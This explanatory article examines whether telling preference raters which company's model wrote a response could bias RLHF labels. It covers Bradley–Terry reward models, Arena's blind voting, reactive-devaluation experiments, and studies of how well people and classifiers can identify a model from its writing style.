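# Does telling raters which model wrote a response change their preference labels?

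## How do human judgements become a reward model?

A preference label records a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these labels from raters, the people they pay or invite to judge responses, and use them to shape how a model answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

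A rater's judgement can depend on both the text of a response and its source label, meaning any statement, true or false, about who or what wrote it. Psychologists have found that people rate an identical proposal lower when they believe an adversary made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. The same might happen when a rater is told that a response came from a rival model, one made by a competitor of the organisation collecting the labels. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of this on working raters, so the evidence comes from experiments on similar cases. The harm such an effect could do depends on how the rater's preference label is used.

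### One label, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives two possible replies to a user who writes to a chatbot in a panic about a presentation due the next day. Reply A acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run, one or two points to get across, and some rest. Reply B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Suppose a rater reads both and picks A. That choice is the preference label. It means only that this rater found A better than B, not that A is correct or even good.

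The usual method for training on such choices goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields six to 36 labelled pairs, and the training set had 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so opinion was already split on many pairs, and a small influence might be enough to change a rater's choice.

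The next step condenses the labels into a reward model. Engineers take a language model and replace its output layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula above assumes that every response has a positive strength, and that A's probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the formula.

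Under Bradley–Terry, the difference r_A − r_B equals the log-odds that a rater picks A over B. The odds are the probability that the rater picks A divided by the probability that the rater picks B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even split gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the output of their reward model in the same way.

If the warm reply scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The odds of a rater choosing the warm reply are then e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, so the formula predicts that 69% of raters will choose it. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference. That difference is the log-odds, and as it grows from 0 in equal steps, the predicted percentage rises by less each time. The first step of 0.8 moves it from 50% to 69%, the second to 83%, and the third to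 92%. A fixed shift in log-odds therefore changes the most choices when the two responses have similar scores.

Nobody sets the scores by hand. Engineers start with a reward model whose scores are poor and adjust it, label by label, to reduce a penalty:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks the warm reply and 1.17 if the rater picks the blunt one. Less expected choices also produce larger corrections, because the pressure to change the gap between the scores equals the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. That pressure is 0.31 towards widening the gap after the expected choice and 0.69 towards narrowing it after the unexpected one. The calculation doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing. If a rater rejected the warm reply because the screen named a competitor as its maker, the fitting procedure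 would lower that reply's score just as if its wording had been worse.

Finally, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model. OpenAI had its model answer another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The raters' choices affect this stage only through the scores, which now apply to prompts and answers that no rater saw.

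Some developers have since moved from reward models that output only a score to generative ones, which write a critique first. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its language models, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry ones. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, trained both types on the same human labels. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, the best generative model scored 84.2% with a single critique per response, against 82.4% for the best Bradley–Terry model, but it needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgement. Switching to a generative model does little to correct biased labels, since both types learn from the same human choices.

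### Two uses, and two kinds of pair

Companies also use preference labels to compare finished models. They score each model as a whole, instead of each response, in order to rank the models. Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors judge InstructGPT after using their labels to help train it. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.7.

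In practice the two uses overlap, because votes cast to compare two models can also help train another. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained the reward model behind a later system on the labels Wang and colleagues had collected, newer human preference data, and part of a set of 140,000 votes from Arena, a public website that ranks finished models.

Whether a source effect could favour one company over another depends more on where the two responses came from than on how the comparison is used. Many training pairs come from a single developer. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of OpenAI's own models. ByteDance likewise had annotators compare responses from its best in-house models for a model that handles images as well as text, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The technical reason is that models differ in how they write. Lambert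 explains that preference labels work better when they are collected on outputs from the model family being trained, or a close relative, than on a mixed pool of other models' answers. Truthful source labels on a single-developer pair would name the same company on both sides, so they might favour a newer version over an older one but could not favour one company over another.

Cross-company pairs can carry that tilt, and some are used in training. Wang and colleagues collected responses from 17 models by NVIDIA, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, using two different models for each prompt. Some pairs will have come from a single company, since Google alone supplied several models, but many must have come from two. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The released dataset has 40,476 samples.

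NVIDIA used two outside firms, Scale AI and Translated, to recruit and manage these raters, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries. Reactive devaluation requires an "other side", so the analogy may not fit contractors, who may feel no rivalry with Google on NVIDIA's behalf. An NVIDIA employee judging a competitor's answer might well feel that rivalry.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more recent case, an RLHF stage in which a language model replaces the human rater. This reward model compares every response from the NVIDIA model in training with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4. If a company name could sway the comparison, it would do so by influencing the reward model.

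The large laboratories do not disclose how much of each kind of pair they collect, and Lambert counts preference data collection among the most opaque parts of the process. But developers' preference for collecting labels on their own models' outputs suggests that reward models are less exposed to rival names than rankings are. Rankings of competing products consist largely of cross-company pairs, because their readers want to compare companies' products.

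### Arena and its rule on names

The best-known public case is Arena, until recently called Chatbot Arena. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, calls it the "go-to leaderboard" for the most capable AI systems.

Anyone can vote on Arena. In Battle Mode, a visitor types a prompt and receives two responses without names. The site shows both models' names only after the visitor votes for one of the responses, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The next prompt goes to a newly drawn pair. In the original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), voters could also declare a tie or mark both responses as bad, and could keep chatting with the anonymous pair until they could pick a winner. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50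 models.

Arena's statisticians then fit the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its battles against Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a gap of about 1.15 in log-odds. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the public list, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena also shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works*.

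Blinding means hiding the source of a response from the person judging it, and Arena has based its ranking on blind votes from the start. When it published its first results, after a week and 4,700 valid votes, it analysed only the votes cast while the model names were hidden. Users can still vote after the names appear, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes do not affect the ranking. Arena also has a separate Side by Side mode, in which users pick two models by name. It collects those votes for research and leaves them out of the public ranking.

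Hiding a model's name on the screen does not help if the name appears in the conversation, for instance because the user asks the model who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mention a model such as Claude or a company such as OpenAI.

Arena gives fairness and the removal of "potential bias" as its reasons for anonymity. The rule is a precaution that keeps named votes out of the ranking, and it doesn't establish that those votes would have been different if they were anonymous. Comparing the site's named and anonymous votes is an obvious but rough check, because people who choose their own models may also ask different questions and receive different answers, and a rival model's response can lose a named vote because it is worse.

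A clean test has to keep the responses the same and change only the name. In an invented example, raters are randomly assigned to two groups, and both groups see the same two replies to the nervous speaker. The first group sees no names, and 69% choose the warm reply. The second group sees a competitor's name above the warm reply, and 62% choose it. The seven-point drop is the source effect, the change in a judgement that the source label causes when the text stays the same. In log-odds, the preference falls from 0.8 to about 0.5, and that difference of 0.3 is the source shift, written δ (delta). Whether real raters behave this way is an empirical question.

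## What is reactive devaluation, and what did the first experiments find?

Stanford psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed reactive devaluation in 1988 to explain why two sides in a dispute so often fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) later listed it among the psychological obstacles to peace, along with overconfidence and loss aversion. They described it as a tendency to devalue a concession once it has been "put on the table", especially by an adversary.

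Under that description, a proposal may lose value because it has become a real offer or because of who is offering it. A model's response has an author, but nobody offers it to the rater as a concession. Experiments that changed only the proposal's author are therefore closer to the rater's situation than experiments that changed only whether the proposal had been offered.

### The arms-control survey

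In 1986 Stillinger and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and asked them about a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once, then get rid of the rest over about 15 years. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had proposed it shortly before, but it had received little notice. The researchers told some respondents that the plan came from Gorbachev, others that it came from President Reagan, and others that it came from a group of unnamed analysts. They kept only the answers of people who said they had not already heard of the plan.

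The chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reports that 90% of respondents who thought the plan was Reagan's called it favourable to the United States or even-handed. That fell to 80% among those who thought it was the analysts' and 44% among those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

Attributing the plan to Gorbachev instead of the analysts lowered support for it by about 1.6 in log-odds, and attributing it to Reagan raised support by about 0.8. So roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two leaders came from marking down the adversary, and the rest from favour towards the respondents' own president. This split assumes respondents saw the analysts as neutral, but some may have pictured American experts. Either way, the shifts are very large compared with the source shift of 0.3 in the invented example of the nervous speaker.

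Like raters, the pedestrians read a text with a name attached and had no part in any negotiation. But the researchers asked them whom the plan favoured, and the author's identity is real evidence about that, since a Soviet leader would be unlikely to propose something he expected to hurt the Soviet Union. A rater decides which of two responses is better for a user, and the name of the company behind a response is usually much weaker evidence about that.

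The survey's figures also come from Ross's summary. Stillinger and colleagues had a manuscript under review at a psychology journal in 1991, but the journal seems never to have published it.

### Concessions that lose value once offered

The next studies used a dispute at Stanford, the researchers' own campus, where students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Stillinger and colleagues described two compromises to the students. Under "specific divestment", the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. Under the "deadline" plan, it would sell its shares in all companies doing business in South Africa two years later if the country had not done enough to dismantle apartheid by then.

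The researchers varied which plan students believed the university was about to adopt, and asked them which plan was the bigger concession. Among students who believed that neither plan was imminent, 69% chose specific divestment. The share was 85% among those who believed the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, and 40% among those who believed it was about to adopt specific divestment. Students tended to see a plan as a smaller concession when the university seemed ready to adopt it.

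Of the early experiments, this one is closest in format to a preference label, because each student compared two fixed texts and picked one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the log-odds of choosing specific divestment fell by about 1.2 from the 69% baseline when that plan was about to be offered, and rose by about 0.9 when the deadline plan was about to be offered.

We can't assume those numbers hold for model responses, though, because the study didn't compare a friendly author with a hostile one, which is the comparison that matters for a rival model. Both compromises involved the same university, and the researchers changed only which one it was ready to grant. The study therefore measures how people's view of a concession changes when it becomes available.

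The university eventually announced its own divestment plan, and the researchers surveyed students about it before and after the announcement. Students valued the plan more highly while it was still hypothetical. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because other things may have changed in the meantime, such as the arguments students were hearing from activists. Ross also reports a laboratory experiment, which gave a weaker result than the campus studies.

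Mark Lepper and colleagues then tested the effect without a political conflict. Their participants played a student who wants more reward for work on a joint project with a professor. The professor offers one concession and withholds another. Participants tended to value the offered concession less than they would have if the professor had withheld it, even though they did not see the professor as an opponent. The effect therefore doesn't require an adversary, which suggests that if raters devalue a rival model's responses, part of that devaluation has nothing to do with rivalry.

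Not every negotiator shows reactive devaluation. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) had participants negotiate the terms of a student loan face to face, some as the student and some as the financial aid officer. Only the officers devalued the proposals they received from the other side. Participants also came to like a proposal more after offering or accepting it themselves. If the role a person plays for an hour can determine whether the effect appears, finding it among peace negotiators is poor evidence that raters show it too.

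### Israeli and Palestinian peace plans

The best published evidence on authorship comes from three studies using plans from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, reported in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002). In study 1, Israeli Jews evaluated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government.

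Study 2 used a Palestinian plan and added Israeli Arabs as judges. Jews and Arabs each devalued the plan when they believed the other side had written it. Study 1 alone could be explained by a belief, shared by everyone, that Palestinian negotiators are less competent or less credible. But that belief would lead Jewish and Arab judges to devalue the plan under the same label, and they devalued it under opposite labels. The effect must therefore depend on the relation between the judge and the supposed author.

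Study 2 also divided the Jewish participants into hawks, who take a hard line in the conflict, and doves, who are readier to compromise. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, Arab participants saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The Jewish hawks did too, even though the proposal supposedly came from their own government, but the doves did not.

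The "other side" is therefore whoever the judge sees that way, and nationality or employment may predict this poorly. A contractor who judges responses for NVIDIA might even dislike the company, so truthfully naming NVIDIA's model as the source of a response could lower the contractor's rating of it. An experimenter who assumes that every rater sides with the company collecting the preference labels could average raters who favor the company with raters who dislike it and find no effect.

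### Changed inference and changed preference

Ross describes two kinds of possible explanation. Either the label changes what people believe about the content, or their beliefs stay the same and they want the content less simply because someone is offering it.

Under the inference explanation, a person who hears that an adversary has proposed a plan reasons that the adversary must expect to gain from it. The person then rereads the terms more suspiciously, looking for loopholes and omissions and interpreting vague wording less generously. As a result, the person is in effect judging a different plan from the one a neutral reader would see. In Study 3, Maoz and colleagues examined how far differences in the way people interpret a proposal's terms account for the devaluation.

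Ross points out that it can be reasonable to treat authorship as evidence. A used-car buyer, for example, may well wonder why the owner is selling. But this reasoning can go too far, as when the US congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Russians would accept only an arms treaty that served their interests, and that such a treaty could not serve America's. The first claim is sensible. The second assumes that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, but both sides gain from avoiding a nuclear war.

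Preferences can also change without such reasoning. People sometimes want what they can't have and lose interest once they can have it. Psychologists explain this with reactance theory, which holds that people value an option more when they feel that someone is blocking it. A student who hears that the university will grant specific divestment but not the deadline plan may start to want the deadline plan. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could add to this, because real offers usually ask for something in return.

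The clearest evidence for a cause other than inference comes from a later version of the professor role-play. Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011), in *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*, had some participants focus on an important personal value before judging the professor's concession. Psychologists use this exercise, called self-affirmation, to make people feel less threatened. It significantly reduced the tendency to devalue the offered concession relative to one the professor had not offered.

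Thinking about a personal value gives participants no new information about a professor's offer, so the exercise should not have changed the devaluation if it were only an inference about the terms. In a second study, Ward and colleagues replicated the result and tested several other explanations. The exercise did not work by making participants feel more deserving or think better of the professor, and neither distraction nor a good mood explained its effect. Ward and colleagues concluded that the effect stems more from motivation than from explicit reasoning. This conclusion applies to a professor's offer, and inference could still play a larger role when people devalue an enemy's peace plan.

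Ross's remedies include attributing a proposal to a neutral party and forewarning people about the effect. The arms-control survey directly supports neutral attribution, since respondents viewed the same plan far more favourably when it was attributed to the analysts than when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Neutral attribution is often hard to arrange in diplomacy because governments usually know who wants what. It should be much easier in preference labelling, where a rater rarely needs to know who wrote a response. Blinding goes further by naming no author.

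Forewarning looks less dependable. Someone who reads a plan under Gorbachev's name never learns how they would have judged it under Reagan's, so even after a warning they know which way to correct but not how far. Some people will ignore the warning, and others may overcorrect and favour the adversary.

### What a rater doesn't have

Most of these experiments involve a concession, a stake in the outcome or an adversary, and the strongest involve all three. A rater comparing two chatbot replies may encounter none of them.

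Rating involves no concession, which matters most for changed preference. The rater sees both the warm reply and the blunt one, and picking one doesn't take the other away, so neither is being offered or withheld. The divestment and professor studies have little bearing on preference labels, because people in them compared what they could have with what they couldn't.

Raters usually have no stake in the terms either. People reading a peace plan can lose land or safety under it, whereas a contractor loses nothing if a stranger gets poor advice about a presentation. Visitors to Arena do have a stake, since they want a good answer to their own question, but that gives them a reason to focus on the text. The author's motives matter in a few special cases. If a user asks which company's chatbot to buy, a rater has good reason to distrust a reply from a company that sells one.

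Inference about content applies better to preference labels, because it requires only a text that can be read in more than one way. If a reply to a medical question recommends seeing a doctor, a rater who trusts the company behind it may find this careful, while one who dislikes the company may find it evasive. The model's name may also be a clue to whether claims the rater can't check are true. A rater who has often found invented references in a model's replies is right to doubt the next one, but even a reasonable use of the name can give a reward model a misleading label.

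Seeing a rival's name on a response probably isn't enough to make a rater treat the rival as an adversary. *Respect and political disagreement*, a paper on how people evaluate an opposing group's arguments, explains that group members are motivated to judge information harshly when it threatens their shared identity, especially if they identify strongly with the group. A contractor who judges replies for several companies in the same month has little reason to identify with any of them.

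Rating chocolates with political labels is closer to the rater's situation than judging peace plans, because nobody is negotiating and little depends on the answer. In an experiment in *Politically Contaminated Clothes, Chocolates, and Charities*, participants rated chocolates twice, and some saw a political party linked to the chocolates before the second rating. Ratings of neutral chocolates rose by 1.58 points in the control group but fell by 0.48 points among participants who saw the chocolates linked to the party they liked least. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a modest effect. Links to the participant's favourite party, or to both sides at once, produced changes that did not differ reliably from the control group's.

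A disliked name can therefore lower a judgement even when there is no concession to resent. But the label had no effect on chocolates that participants first saw at the second rating. The researchers concluded that association with the disliked party had cancelled the boost that familiarity normally gives. Raters nearly always see a response for the first time, so the null result for new chocolates is arguably the closer comparison. Party loyalty is also probably stronger than most people's feelings about AI companies.

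### Four effects that are easy to confuse

If a company's raters score a response lower when it is labeled with a competitor's name, reactive devaluation is one possible explanation, but at least three others could produce the same drop.

Raters may distrust AI in general. If they compare a response labelled as coming from a rival's model with an unlabelled one, or with one labelled as a person's work, the rival's name may only remind them that a machine wrote the text. They may also defer to prestige, preferring a famous company's response to an obscure competitor's for reasons unrelated to their own loyalties.

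The third alternative is favour towards one's own side. Sherman, Brookfield and Ortosky (2017), in *Intergroup conflict and barriers to common ground*, discuss a political version, a bias towards going along with one's own group that psychologists call "party over policy", and treat it separately from reactive devaluation. A rater could give the home company's model a bonus while treating all other companies alike. In a direct comparison between the home model and a rival, that bonus can't be distinguished from a penalty on the rival.

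Separating the four effects requires at least three source labels on the same text: the rater's own company, a rival, and a neutral AI developer that does not compete with that company. The neutral developer should be about as well known as the other two. Each effect then predicts a different pattern across the three labels.

| Effect | Own company's label | Neutral label | Rival's label |
|---|---|---|---|
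| Reactive devaluation | Same as neutral | Baseline | Below neutral |
| Favour towards one's own side | Above neutral | Baseline | Same as neutral |
| Distrust of AI in general | Same as neutral | Below a human label | Same as neutral |
| Deference to a prestigious name | Depends on its fame | Depends on its fame | Depends on its fame |

The chocolate ratings fit the first row, because they fell for the disliked party and did not reliably rise for the favourite. The arms-control survey fits a mixture of the first two rows, since Reagan's name raised support for the plan and Gorbachev's lowered it by more. Study 1 by Maoz and colleagues compared only an Israeli label with a Palestinian one, so it shows a gap between the two sides but not how much of that gap comes from hostility and how much from loyalty.

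Prestige is the hardest of the three to rule out, because no two companies are equally famous. Researchers can address this by keeping the label and changing the judge, as Maoz and colleagues did when they gave the same plan to Jews and Arabs. Google is as famous to its own employees as it is to NVIDIA's. If seeing Google's name shifts both groups' judgements by the same amount, prestige or a general view of Google's models is the more likely cause. If only the NVIDIA employees mark the response down, the judge's affiliation matters, but the neutral label is still needed to tell whether the cause is hostility at NVIDIA or loyalty at Google.

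## How can a rater find out which model wrote a response?

A model's name can change a preference label only if the rater knows, or thinks they know, which model wrote the response. Some raters learn the name from the job, and some find it in the response itself. The rest can only guess from the response's style. A wrong guess can also change the label, because a rater who mistakes an obscure company's model for ChatGPT will react to it as ChatGPT.

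### When the job or the response gives the name

In 2023 Scale AI, one of the two firms NVIDIA later used to recruit raters, ran a project to improve Bard, the Google chatbot that became Gemini. Workers had instructions to beat GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and according to one document they could earn a 15% bonus for doing so. The comparisons involved answers that people had rewritten, not Bard's raw output. Scale and Google both deny that ChatGPT's outputs were used to train any model.

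These workers knew which company they were competing against before they read any answers, so removing model names from the screen would not have hidden the rival's identity. The bonus also gave them a personal reason to want GPT-4 to lose. If a worker on such a project also decides whether a rewrite has won, a vote against GPT-4 could reflect the bonus, pride in the rewrite, or an honest view that the rewrite is better, without any hostility to OpenAI. The project is therefore good evidence that raters can know who the rival is, but it gives little support to the claim that this knowledge biases them.

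A year later, contractors working on Gemini learned a rival model's name by accident. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI* summarises internal correspondence seen by TechCrunch. The contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or another model had answered better, using criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. They noticed references to Claude on Google's comparison platform, and at least one response included "I am Claude, created by Anthropic."

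After one response like that, contractors know that Claude is in the pool and can look for it in other responses. In an internal chat, one Gemini contractor wrote that Claude's safety settings were the strictest. Techzine also mentions a prompt that Claude refused to answer, while a contractor objected to Gemini's response because it included nudity and bondage. A contractor who thinks Claude is the strictest model may well attribute the next refusal to Claude, whichever model wrote it. That could help or hurt Claude, depending on whether the contractor finds refusals careful or annoying. The remarks in the report are more critical of Gemini than of Claude, which reactive devaluation would not predict, though a few chat messages are weak evidence.

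Google said that it compares models' outputs for evaluation and does not train Gemini on Anthropic's models. If so, any bias in these labels would have distorted Google's evaluation of Gemini, but not a reward model. The Decoder noted that Google is an investor in Anthropic, so it is also unclear how much of a rival Anthropic was.

Models usually identify themselves when asked. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of Arena by researchers at Google and several universities, reports that when seven models were repeatedly asked "Who are you?", each gave its own name or its developer's in more than 90% of its replies. Most prompts don't ask this, and Arena discards conversations in which a name comes up. But even if a filter like this discards the conversation, a paid rater who saw the model name itself still remembers how it writes.

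### What software can tell from the text

Even when raters see no model name, the writing differs from one model to the next. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per chatbot, and it correctly identified the source of the remaining responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two chatbots to choose between, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

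Much of the signal is in word choice, since shuffling the words of each response barely lowered the classifier's accuracy. The models' responses must also differ in content, because the classifier still got more than 90% right after another model rephrased or translated them. Instructions about length and format also made little difference. In a test with four smaller models, a limit of 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

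Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues asked the classifier to distinguish four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for random guessing. Style is therefore a better clue to the company than to the version, and knowing the company is enough to tell whether a response came from a rival.

The Arena study reached similar figures with much simpler programs, which did little more than count words. For most of the models tested, these programs could tell the model's responses from those of all the others with more than 95% accuracy. Using only the total number of words in a response gave 67% to 78% accuracy on English prompts, compared with 50% for random guessing.

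All this software was first trained on responses labelled with the model that wrote them. The strongest language models no longer need that training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to another language model and asked who had written it, without offering a list of candidates. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 97.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 59%. Accuracy may be lower on chat replies, which are often shorter than the finished pieces tested here.

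None of these detectors named the right company for more than 35% of the texts from the other eight developers. They also rarely named the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026.

Their mistakes also followed a pattern. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. Desai and colleagues connect this to distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which can pass on the other model's style. If human raters make the same mistake, those with a grudge against Anthropic, Claude's developer, would also be less likely to vote for Kimi K3. A study that checked only whether raters marked down Claude's own responses would miss that part of the effect.

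Language models differ in how well they can recognise which model wrote a text. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested this on political analyses, where chance was 20%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored about 24%. Claude scored 70% without any training for the task, and it recognised 79% of its own texts but only 62% of GPT's and 44% of Mistral's. Leaving model names out of the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI judge used in place of human raters is blind.

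### What a rater notices

These figures don't measure what a person would notice, because a classifier can weigh thousands of small differences in word frequency at once and people don't read that way. The most direct comparison is with the researchers who built the 97% classifier. When they tried the task by eye, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time with just two models to choose between, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. That is an informal figure from a few specialists who had spent months on these texts, and ordinary raters would probably do worse.

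Guesses of that quality would let only part of a source effect into the preference labels. Suppose a rater sees one response from the home company and one from a rival, guesses which is which, and marks down the supposed rival by δ in log-odds. A correct guess costs the rival δ. A wrong guess costs the home company δ, which helps the rival by the same amount. If the rater guesses correctly with probability a, the rival's average loss is

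aδ − (1 − a)δ = (2a − 1)δ

The average loss is a fifth of δ at 60% accuracy and two-fifths at 70%. With the source shift of 0.3 from the invented example of the nervous speaker, hiding the names would cut the average loss to between 0.06 and 0.12. If people could match the classifier's 97%, the loss would still be 0.28, and hiding the names would barely help. The calculation assumes that raters act on a hunch as firmly as on a printed name. Many will be less sure, which would make the true loss smaller.

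Practice makes a large difference, at least on the easier question of whether an AI wrote a text at all. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to sort news and magazine articles into human-written and AI-written ones. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did no better than chance, labeling 57% of the AI articles as AI-written but also more than half of the human ones. Five people who regularly used the models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and seldom mislabeled a human one. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of the study's 300 articles.

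These regular users' skill was partly specific to the models they knew. One of them had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of words that AI overuses. This person detected 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but 80% of those by Claude, with many more false alarms. Another detected 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. Other annotators who didn't know Claude still detected its articles well, so experience with one model often carries over to others, but not reliably.

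Russell and colleagues did not ask which company's model had written an article, so their results are only indirect evidence here. A rater who uses ChatGPT all day may recognise its writing without being able to tell Claude from Gemini. That would be enough to identify both responses in a comparison between ChatGPT and a known rival, because the one that doesn't sound like ChatGPT must be the rival's. The inexperienced annotators rated their own confidence at 4 out of 5 on average, although their guesses were no better than chance. Raters like them could act on firm but false beliefs about which model wrote a response.

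Some of the clues are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. The detectors that Desai and colleagues tested explained each of their answers, and together the explanations give a profile of each company's style. GPT's texts hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude's treat opposing views generously, use dry humor and have spaces around their dashes. Gemini's are full of adjectives and clichés, and its news articles include invented named sources. These are tendencies, and a trait could enter a profile if a detector cited it in as few as a quarter of a company's texts of one kind. A rater who relies on one trait will often find it missing, or find it in another company's text.

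People do learn to recognize habits like these from everyday work. *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?*, on the website Refactoring English, asked readers which of several software design documents had a human author. One reader correctly identified Claude Opus as the author of one document because it estimated the hours needed for each milestone, which the reader had often seen Claude do. This is a single anecdote, and people solving an authorship puzzle are looking for clues, which raters usually aren't.

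### What happens when researchers ask the judges

Medical researchers often have doctors grade chatbots' answers without showing them the chatbots' names, and a few have checked whether the doctors could still tell where the answers came from. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to questions about oral cancer from the same models with and without access to the official German treatment guideline. The researchers replaced the models' names with codes and deleted every citation, because citations would have revealed which answers used the guideline. Three specialists then graded the answers and guessed whether the model had used the guideline for each one. They were right in 98.5% of nearly 1,500 guesses.

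Vollmer and colleagues concluded that the blinding had failed and stopped relying on the human grades to show what caused the improvement. However, the specialists were distinguishing between two kinds of system, not between two companies' versions of the same kind. An answer that draws on the guideline contains different facts, which someone who knows the guideline will notice. Two good chatbots answering an everyday question may differ far less in substance.

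In any test of this sort, correct guesses show that raters' beliefs about the source could have influenced their labels, but not that they did. The researchers suspect that guideline-based answers were recognisable partly because they were more complete. If so, the specialists may have judged an answer to be good first and inferred its source afterwards. Similarly, a rater who believes that Google makes the best model, and always guesses "Google" for the better response, will be right fairly often if the belief is true, even if it never influenced the rater's labels.

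A study of cancer treatment advice seems to point the other way. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three specialists graded answers from five language models after the researchers had removed names and formatting and put every text in the same font. None reported recognising or suspecting which model wrote an answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the specialists may not have mentioned a guess if nobody asked for one. Still, it fits the idea that blood cancer specialists have little reason to know the writing styles of models such as DeepSeek.

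It appears that no one has published a test in which working preference raters had to name the company behind each response. The closest evidence comes from researchers who study models' styles, freelancers sorting human from AI articles, and doctors grading answers in their own field. This evidence suggests that most raters recognise a particular company's model somewhat better than chance, and that a minority of heavy users do much better.

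### How evaluators describe their blinding

Raters may be able to identify a model from the style or content of its response, even when its name is hidden. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do professional work in 44 occupations. Experts in each field ranked finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without being told who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which gave them plenty of time to notice a style. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but did not alter style or content. It acknowledges in a footnote that experts may still have been able to work out the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

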